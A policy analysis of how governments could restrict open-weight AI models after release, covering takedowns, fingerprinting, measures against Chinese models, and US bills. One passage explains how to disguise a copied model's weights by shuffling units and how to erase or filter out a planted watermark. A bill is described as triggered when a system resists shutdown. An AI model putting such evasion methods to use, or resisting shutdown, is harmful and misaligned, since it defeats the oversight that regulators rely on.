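The notices did not stop the torrents. The leaker used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop found LLaMA easily available through several torrents, and someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. In June 2023, two senators complained to Meta that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

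A government trying to recall an open model would be in a weaker legal position than Meta, which claimed to own the weights and had never allowed the public to copy them. The MIT License gives everyone permission to copy, so a copyright notice would have no basis against a model released under it. Officials would need a separate legal power to order a takedown.

### The developer and the hosting site

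The developer is the easiest party to reach. Officials could order an American company to take down its download page, close any hosted version and stop publishing updates. Unlike the suspension of Anthropic's closed models, these orders would leave existing copies in use. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

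The most obvious place to block access is Hugging Face, where users have uploaded more than three million models. Much AI software downloads a model automatically from its Hugging Face page, so removing the page would keep the model from many people who would not look for another copy. But anyone who already has the weights can upload them again under a different name, and the site would have to recognise them to take them down again.

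### Recognising a copy

The simplest method is exact file matching. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 version. Identical files always produce the same hash, and in practice different files produce different ones. A site that has the hash of a banned file can check every upload against it with little computation and almost no risk of removing the wrong file.

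However, changing one weight by a tiny amount gives the file a completely different hash, even though the model behaves as before. Users who aren't trying to evade enforcement also often alter weight files by converting them to other formats, splitting them into smaller pieces, or fine-tuning the model.

Users also compress models through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At two bytes per weight, Reflection AI's Beam needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At half a byte per weight, it takes up about 250 gigabytes and could fit on four. The compressed model usually loses a little ability, and a check for exact copies of the weights would not connect it to the original.

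Fingerprinting looks for a resemblance instead. An investigator who has both sets of weights can calculate how closely they agree, for example with the cosine similarity:

s = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights at the same position in the two models. The result is usually close to 1 for a model and its fine-tuned or compressed version, because fine-tuning and compression change most weights only slightly. It is usually close to 0 for two models trained separately.

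Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat this comparison by shuffling the units within a layer of the neural network and rearranging their connections to match. The model gives the same answers because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. An investigator may be able to undo the shuffle by matching units that have similar connections in the two models, though this takes more work than comparing hashes.

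If a company offers the suspected copy only as a hosted service, the investigator can't see the weights. The investigator can still test the service for a mark if the original developer planted one before release, for instance by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. But further training can erase the mark, and the company can filter out the reply.

Without a planted mark, similar answers from two models are weak evidence that a company copied the weights, because distillation can produce them too. Outsiders also cannot easily settle the White House accusation that Moonshot AI distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot AI denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

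Even a good fingerprint shows only which model a derivative came from. Whoever modified it may have removed the dangerous ability or added a new one. A ban on every derivative of a dangerous model would therefore include harmless ones, and a narrower ban would require someone to test each derivative. Investigators also have to find a copy before they can fingerprint it.

### Beyond the hosting site

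An American order could also reach mirrors (other sites carrying the same files) that operate in the United States. It would have little effect on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site run by Alibaba, or on people sharing the files by torrent.

#### Cloud companies

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a review is effective only if the government bans models that fail it. He thinks such a ban would be easier to enforce than critics suppose, because bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers belonging to companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law.

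The LLaMA leak counts against part of this argument, since people who used the torrents did not need a hosting platform. MacCarthy's point about servers is stronger. The smallest LLaMA takes up about 14 gigabytes, or 3.5 when compressed to half a byte per weight, so it can run on a laptop. But few people own the equipment to run a model the size of Beam, even compressed, so most would have to rent it.

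How well a cloud company could enforce a ban depends on what it sells. Some companies, known as inference providers, run models themselves and charge customers for each request. They choose which models to offer, so they could easily drop a banned one, and officials could easily check that they had. Others rent out machines on which customers install whatever they like. These companies would have to search their customers' files, which may hold confidential data, for both exact and altered copies of the model.

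Strict rules could also push customers towards less careful companies. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers" (quoted in The Decoder, *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*).

#### Businesses and private machines

Established businesses would mostly obey a ban because they are audited and have contracts and reputations to protect, but as Amodei pointed out, they are unlikely to carry out attacks. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

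MacCarthy replies that people make the same objection to gun control, and that government bans on guns have greatly improved public safety. He argues that a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary users as stolen credit cards.

This argument is good for crimes that many people commit casually, such as fraud, because even a small obstacle will deter some of them. It is less persuasive for a biological attack, where the worry is a small, determined group that needs only one copy. Weights are also much easier to duplicate than guns, so seizing some copies does little to make them scarcer.

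Officials have no practical way to find every private copy of a model, because someone who runs it on a private machine doesn't need to contact the developer, a hosting site or a cloud company. Police could find the weights while searching a suspect's computer for another reason, and a law against possessing them might then support an extra charge.

Copies abroad also raise a problem of jurisdiction. MacCarthy considers jurisdiction, more than the openness of the weights, the main gap in enforcement and wants the United States to close it by cooperating with other countries, particularly China.

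### Measures against Chinese models

An American review duty would not bind a Chinese developer. Moonshot AI can publish Kimi from Beijing, where American officials cannot inspect its unreleased models, and a fine would be hard to collect unless the company had assets within their reach. The government can, however, put pressure on the American companies that buy, host or run Chinese models, and on those that supply the chips. It considered several such measures during 2026 but adopted only some.

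| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or a trade blacklist | American companies dealing with Chinese developers | Considered in July, not adopted |
| Ban on cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers | American cloud companies | Considered in July, not adopted |
| Removal of DeepSeek products from federal systems | Agencies and their contractors | In force |
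| Public disclosure of Chinese models in use | American businesses | Under discussion in November, not adopted |
| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chip exporters and data centres | In force since 19 November |

#### The retreat from sanctions

Officials had been looking for ways to discourage Chinese open models since 2025, according to an Axios report relayed by The Decoder. They considered making American companies that host these models liable for them and subject to security requirements. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 strengthened supporters of tighter restrictions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

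A letter from 179 start-ups on 22 July told the administration that cutting off foreign models would act as "a tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. After this and other protests from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times account cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

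Sanctions would have had a limited effect on weights that were already public. A trade blacklist restricts sales to Moonshot AI, such as chips, but does not by itself stop anyone from downloading the company's Kimi weights. Broader sanctions could stop Americans from paying for its hosted service, but a business that runs Kimi on its own machines may never have to deal with Moonshot AI. The proposed restrictions on cloud companies could have affected more users if they covered the models themselves and not only business with their developers.

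#### Federal purchasing

The government has more control over its own computers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* dates the order to 24 July, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. The department published it on 20 October. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not apply to private businesses or individuals.

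The civilian order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders with narrower definitions, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

The government relies on contractors to report what they use in order to enforce the civilian order. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, including into their subcontractors' products, and report anything they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). This could uncover derivatives that file matching would miss, if suppliers know which model they started from and disclose it.

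Most of the stated reasons for the order do not apply to weights run on an American computer. The department was worried about DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data its service collects and flaws in its iPhone app, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. An agency that downloaded the weights and ran them on an isolated computer would not send its prompts to China. The order also isn't based on any test of what the models can do, so it is a poor substitute for a safety review.

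The order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

#### The disclosure proposal

Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, Reuters reported on 18 November (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Hindustan Times). They wanted to discourage companies from using the models while avoiding a ban that would anger the industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

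Airbnb, one of the companies the rule would affect, said it used only a limited number of Chinese models and ran them through approved American providers. It could comply easily because it knows what it uses. But the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a business that bought Cursor's product might not know it was using a derivative of a Chinese model. The rule would have to specify how far back a company must trace the origins of its models.

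With disclosure, officials would know which companies to contact if testers later found a serious flaw in a model, but disclosure would not make any model safer. Criminals and foreign governments would presumably not disclose anything.

#### Chips and overseas data centres

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November applies much earlier in a model's life. Chinese companies can get round limits on buying advanced chips by renting them in other countries. The rule requires a licence to export such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter has reason to know that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

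The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in American export rules, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The department counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips over several sites.

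The rule may delay new Chinese models. VOA relayed a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule, and that one source thought the restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot AI's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. These are predictions from unnamed sources, and the department will still consider requests for permission case by case. Chinese developers may also be able to train more models on Huawei chips.

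Limiting access to chips can slow a foreign developer before it has a model to publish, while a takedown can only happen after publication. But the limits apply to harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and Kimi K3 remains available.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia would have an unusual role in any attempt to control open weights. On 3 September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, where it has published more than 500 of its own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. The purchase had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, so Nemotron 4 Super could come out while Hugging Face is still independent.

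The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in a merger and don't prove wrongdoing. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang has promised that Hugging Face will support open models "from every model builder" and that users will not need Nvidia's chips.

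The purchase would make some enforcement simpler. Officials who wanted to stop distribution of a Nemotron model could make a single request to Nvidia, which would control both the original download page and the largest collection of derivatives. Nvidia also has the expertise to build good fingerprinting tools and the computing power to run them on many uploads.

Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest. If testers found a danger in Nemotron, Nvidia would have to decide how thoroughly to search its own site for copies of the model. If the dangerous model came from Mistral or Moonshot AI, Nvidia would be policing a competitor. Removing the rival model might help Nemotron, while keeping it would attract users and increase demand for chips. Other developers would have reason to doubt Nvidia's motives whichever it chose.

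Huang's promise covers competition between developers and chipmakers, but not what Hugging Face would do with a model that had failed a government test or had never been tested. A takedown rule would be more credible if someone outside Nvidia decided which models to remove and Hugging Face had to publish a record of each removal. Hugging Face's public notice about LLaMA in 2023 is a small precedent for that kind of openness.

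The concentration of open models on Hugging Face helps enforcement only to a limited extent. If developers come to distrust the site, they can publish elsewhere, possibly on sites that American officials cannot reach.

### Penalties for publishing without a review

A penalty for skipping review avoids most of these problems because officials do not have to find any copies. They only need to show that a developer released a qualifying model without submitting it for review. The release is public and usually carries the developer's name and a date. If the penalty is large enough, a company will take it into account before it uploads the weights.

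Several American bills would penalize developers that fail to meet their duties. A fixed fine of a few million dollars would be a small expense for Nvidia but could close a start-up. Basing the fine on revenue would address that difference. Nvidia might worry more about losing government contracts than about paying a fine.

This approach works best on established American companies. It does little against a foreign developer with no American assets, or an anonymous person who leaks weights. Meta did not choose to publish LLaMA to everyone, so a rule against unreviewed publication would have prevented the leak only if it also required Meta to protect the files. The senators who wrote to Meta in 2023 thought its vetting of researchers had been minimal. Copies that testers and early partners hold during a review would need protection too.

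Congress could also require hosting sites such as Hugging Face to hold back a new model above the review threshold until the developer showed that testers had examined it. That would be much easier than searching three million models for altered copies, because only a few developers can train a model that capable and most of them publish under their own names. Hugging Face could apply the same check to Kimi and DeepSeek, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate if they wanted American users to find their models easily. MacCarthy similarly suggests making access to the American market conditional on safety rules for all models, foreign and domestic.

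Moonshot AI might respond by publishing on ModelScope instead, and an American user could then upload the weights to Hugging Face under another name. The check would still delay the model's arrival on the most convenient site and keep cautious businesses from using it for a while. After release, withdrawal orders, which EU regulators can also issue, can similarly limit a model's use by ending hosted services and stopping most new downloads.

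## American attempts to make reporting or review compulsory

Congress has not passed a law requiring review, so developers face no federal fine for skipping it. The federal government has come closest with a 2023 executive order, in force for less than 15 months, that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

### The 2023 reporting order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Each company had to describe its training plans, state who held the weights and how it protected them, and report the results of its red-team tests. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the requirement covered models trained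 with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The act is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of private ones, but section 705 also lets it demand information from companies. The Commerce Department had long used that section to survey defence suppliers. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun using it on AI developers. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports and expected it to affect no more than 15 companies.

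The order made notification compulsory, but not testing or licensing. It applied equally to open and closed models, though no open model of the time is known to have reached the threshold. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model in 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members then included Google, Meta and Amazon, warned that Biden's order would keep new companies out of the market and greatly expand federal power over innovation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta's Yann LeCun and others wrote to Biden that the order's definition would cover more and more models as AI improved, and that small open developers could not meet requirements designed for large companies. The threshold was high enough to exempt those small developers for the time being.

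The legal objection, which was stronger, was that Biden was using an emergency production law to regulate a product when there was no emergency. Section 705 of that law clearly allows surveys, but a standing duty to report safety tests looks more like regulation. No court ruled on the question before Biden's order ended.

The order also commissioned NTIA's report on open weights, published in July 2024. NTIA decided against restrictions for the time being and advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, judge it against defined benchmarks, and keep the ability to restrict models later. That plan depended on information from developers, and the reports required by Biden's order were the main compulsory source.

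Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty ended with it, and Commerce never finished its rule. A future president could restore the duty by executive order, but a successor could revoke that order too, so a lasting duty would need an act of Congress.

### Four bills

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025.

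House members introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, the day before Nvidia's open letter. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) came from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. All four bills had sponsors from both parties.

| | 2024 Romney bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
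|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations, and either general-purpose or built for a hazardous field | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Computing worth over $100 million, and at least $500 million a year in revenue from the system |
| What the developer submits | Results of a test that the government designs | Weights, code and training data, on request | A public risk report and incident reports; audits from larger companies | Incident reports |
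| To whom | New office in the Commerce Department | Energy Department | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security |
| Approval before release | No permit, but the office can forbid release | None, but the developer must take part in testing | None, but Commerce can issue emergency orders | None |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a forbidden model | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |
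| Does publishing weights count as deployment? | Yes, expressly | Yes, expressly | Yes, by the wording of the definition | Not addressed; covers hosted access |
| Status in early December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | In committee | In committee, with a redraft under way | Introduced, not enacted |

### Few open models would meet the trigger

Three of the bills use the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order. Of the five models compared earlier using Epoch AI's data, only Grok 4 exceeds it. GPT-5 falls short, and Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 17 times as much training compute to reach it.

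A rough calculation shows how capable an open model could become without reaching the threshold. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. Only the weights in use count, and large open models typically use a small share of their weights for any one fragment. Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

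That is less than a tenth of the threshold. If Nemotron 4 Super is roughly this size, none of the three bills would cover it, regardless of its capabilities.

The gap would probably widen, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it. The 2024 bill was better on this point because it would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do in the hazardous fields.

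The AI Kill Switch Act measures computing by its cost on the American cloud market. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the Act's $100 million trigger equals about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the other bills' threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more of it, so this trigger would also exempt stronger models each year unless Homeland Security revised it.

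### How the bills would treat an open release

#### The 2024 bill: a veto

Romney's bill came closest to licensing. A developer would have run the government's test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and sent in the results. A new AI Safety Review Office could then have started a review of up to 90 days and forbidden the release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer would have received an explanation and could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary, with 90 days allowed for either.

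The bill banned the release of a model that the office had already forbidden, but it did not expressly require developers to wait for the office's decision. Commerce could have closed this gap, since the bill let the department set timelines by regulation. Otherwise, a developer could have published an open model the day after submitting its results, and people would have had up to three months to download it before the office forbade its release.

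The bill's baseline was also unusual, because the office would have compared each model with what a person could do without access to any covered model. OpenAI's researchers instead compared gpt-oss with existing open models. Under the bill, the office might have blocked a model even if it added nothing to an equally large one already in circulation. But the bill's baseline does address the researchers' worry that many small steps could add up to a dangerous model.

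Coverage depended on whether people in the United States could use the model, wherever its developer was based. The bill would therefore have applied to a sufficiently large Chinese model on Hugging Face, though a fine would have been hard to collect.

#### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: a test that nobody has to pass

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run the tests, some of them classified, and its testers would have to match the skill of sophisticated attackers. The department could demand a model's weights, which would let it try malicious fine-tuning, something CAISI's published evaluation of GLM-5.2 left out.

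But the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated could publish a model that had done very badly, and the department could only send the developer a report on the risks. The sponsors mainly want to give Congress evidence for a permanent system. The department would have to propose one within 360 days of enactment, including any licensing requirements it thought necessary.

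The bill bans developers from releasing models unless they take part in the programme, but it sets no deadline for the tests. It is unclear whether a developer that has handed over its weights may publish at once or must wait for the department to finish testing. This matters most for open developers, who could do little about findings made after publication.

The duties also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, a phrase the bill does not define. If an open model exceeded the threshold, many companies that fine-tuned it for their own products might have to join the programme or pay at least $1 million a day.

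#### The FRONTIER Act: disclosure, with an emergency brake

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on disclosure and private auditing. It defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly covers posting weights for download. A company that released the weights of a model it had previously offered as closed would normally have to produce a new risk report.

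The duties increase with the size of the company, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a risk report on each new model and tell Commerce about serious incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
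- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a developer must also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate.

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years, or $15.6 billion in three years if it spreads the spending evenly. At that rate, the company would reach the top tier if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

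None of this lets the government test a model before release. A developer may publish its risk report with the weights, which for an open model would often be too late for officials to act on the report.

Commerce could stop an open release by emergency order if it learned of the danger in time. The Secretary would have to conclude that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A first order could last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. The warning would most likely come from a licensed assessor, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the largest companies would have one,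 so Commerce might not be warned about a start-up's model.

An emergency order would also cover versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, so an unconnected business that had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Once Nvidia owned Hugging Face, an order against Nvidia would presumably bind the site as well, which might be the order's most effective feature.

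In return, the proposal would protect developers by making the emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the case for such a rule, describing the June action against Anthropic as a heavy-handed response that used powers not designed with frontier AI in mind and gave the company no due process. The protection is limited, since an official could cite some other reason for acting.

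Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called an earlier draft of the bill the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it as it stood, mostly because it would override too many state laws. He also complained that it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. The emergency power partly addresses this problem, but only for catastrophic and imminent dangers.

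#### The redraft

The version introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, including giving outsiders access to weights for an assessment and obtaining approval before a release. It would therefore have barred states from creating a pre-release review, without creating a federal one.

Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the redraft also includes wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build new models. Neither account mentions a government test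 before release or any special rule for open weights. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### What a fine would cost an open developer

If the 2024 bill had become law and the new office had forbidden Nvidia to release a model, Nvidia could have been fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If Nvidia had posted the weights anyway on 2 March and taken them down on 31 March, the total fine would have depended on how many days the violation lasted.

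| When the violation ends | Days | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication, because the offence is the act of releasing | 1 | $1 million |
| When Nvidia takes the download page down | 30 | $30 million |
| Never, because copies stay in circulation | 365 a year | $365 million a year |

The bill did not settle this, but its definition of deployment, an action to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to a model, best fits the second reading. Under the third, Nvidia would face penalties indefinitely for something it could no longer stop.

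Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open models, or about $14 million a day, so even the harshest reading would add only about 7 per cent to that spending. Its executives would worry far more about the prison term of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day and no maximum, so a developer that did not take part for 30 days would owe at least $30 million. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation, so publishing a model in defiance of an emergency order could cost $300 million over the same period.

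Daily fines are meant to make a company stop a violation. They work well on a closed service, where each day of delay costs the company money and switching the service off ends the harm. An open developer can do little more after release than remove its download page, so a fine deters it only if the amount is large enough to worry it beforehand. A lump sum tied to the model's cost would suit open weights better, and California's legislature passed a bill with penalties of that kind in 2024.

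### Why a shutdown duty fails after publication

That bill was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. In its final form it would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and outside audits, but not state approval. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or about $10 million for a model just above the threshold. The maximum for later violations was 30 per cent.

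The bill also required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model. The original definition mentioned all copies and derivatives, so open developers read it as covering copies on other people's machines, which a developer cannot control after publication. A developer could add a check that requires approval from its server each time the model starts, but anyone with the model's files could delete the check.

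Legislators who want a shutdown duty therefore have to choose which copies of a model it covers. A duty that covers every copy amounts to an unstated ban on open weights, because a developer can comply only by never publishing them. If the duty covers only the copies under the developer's control, an open developer can comply by turning off its own service, and all other copies are unaffected.

Wiener took the narrower option, and amendments in the summer of 2024 limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers no longer faced an impossible requirement, but the bill's most dramatic safeguard would have almost no effect on published models. Some critics remained unhappy. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that August that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if they feared a kill switch.

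Another amendment to SB 1047 divided responsibility for derivatives. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and a very large amount of computing on fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the result. Below that level, the original developer stayed responsible. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so before publishing a model, its developer would have had to consider how a hostile user could modify it. This rule mattered much more for open weights than the shutdown duty did, because developers can act on it while they still have the only copy.

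Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Judging by Kimi K2.5, his objection had some merit as a criticism of compute thresholds.

#### The federal version

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only published weights would have no obligations under it. A developer that also ran a large paid service would have to be able to suspend users, stop the model and shut the system down on that service. It would not have to do this for copies of the weights that others had downloaded, which would be impossible.

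Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available. It could try to cover open developers, but it would then face the same choice Wiener faced.

The power to order a shutdown is also limited. Under the bill's text, the department must first determine that an incident has occurred, for example that a system has resisted a shutdown or caused at least ten deaths. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power more broadly, as applying to a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Requiring an incident first is reasonable when a shutdown would interrupt a service that hospitals may depend on, but for open weights the order would come too late.

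#### What the states adopted instead

California passed a lighter law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and Illinois also requires outside audits. None of these laws requires developers to submit models to the government for testing.

Bullock gives two reasons to doubt how much these laws can achieve. xAI complied with the California law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only cursorily. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. He thinks a federal agency with the power to license auditors and set minimum standards could prevent such competition, though he admits that this depends on the Commerce Department taking the job seriously.

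### Powers that need no new law

The government already has several powers that it could use on an open developer, but none of them fits pre-release review well.

**The Defense Production Act.** Trump or a successor could revive Biden's reporting duty under section 705 if Congress keeps the section in force. Most of the act lapses without periodic renewal. Officials could ask Nvidia for its test results and release dates. The section also mentions inspecting property, so officials might argue that it lets them examine the weights. A court could well find, however, that testing a product goes beyond gathering information. The section does not let officials delay a release. Wilful refusal is punishable by at most a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

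**Export controls.** The action against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that Commerce could cut off a model within days and without a new law. In principle, the department could require a licence to publish certain weights abroad and grant it only after a test, which would effectively be a review. Bullock calls the legal authorities that officials used in June potentially questionable. Applying them to publication would raise harder questions, including constitutional ones.

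The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings in which a foreign country or foreigner has an interest, so it suits measures against Moonshot AI better than testing Nvidia's models. The act exempts "information or informational materials", and someone who shares weights free of charge could argue that the weights qualify.

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports on their business, and it can sue a company that deceives customers about safety. It could therefore demand Nvidia's test results or punish false claims about them. The commission has no general power to delay a product's release until it has tested the product.

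**Purchasing.** Agencies can refuse to buy from a developer that has not submitted its models for testing. This is legally the safest of the five, because the government may set conditions on what it buys. It would influence Nvidia, which wants federal customers, but not an open-weight developer that sells nothing to the government.

Officials could get most of the information they might want with their existing powers. Only export controls come close to allowing a compulsory test with the power to delay an open release, and they carry the greatest legal risk. Bullock also argues for legislating early, because an agency needs years to build the expertise for complex technical regulation. Waiting for an emergency would leave the government with legal powers but few people able to use them. The draft he reviewed would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

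### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act had co-sponsors from both parties but was still in committee as of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows the Hawley–Blumenthal bill at the same stage. Unless Congress acts in its last weeks, both bills and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse in January and have to be reintroduced.

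Democrats can pass a bill in the House with their new majority, but they would need at least four Republicans in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A compulsory review that Trump opposed would therefore be very unlikely to become law before 2029.

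He might not oppose every version. Bullock notes that senior officials had considered compulsory licensing modeled on drug approval, and the September accord allowed for its commitments to be made law later. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and requiring developers to hand over open weights for testing would be hard to describe that way.

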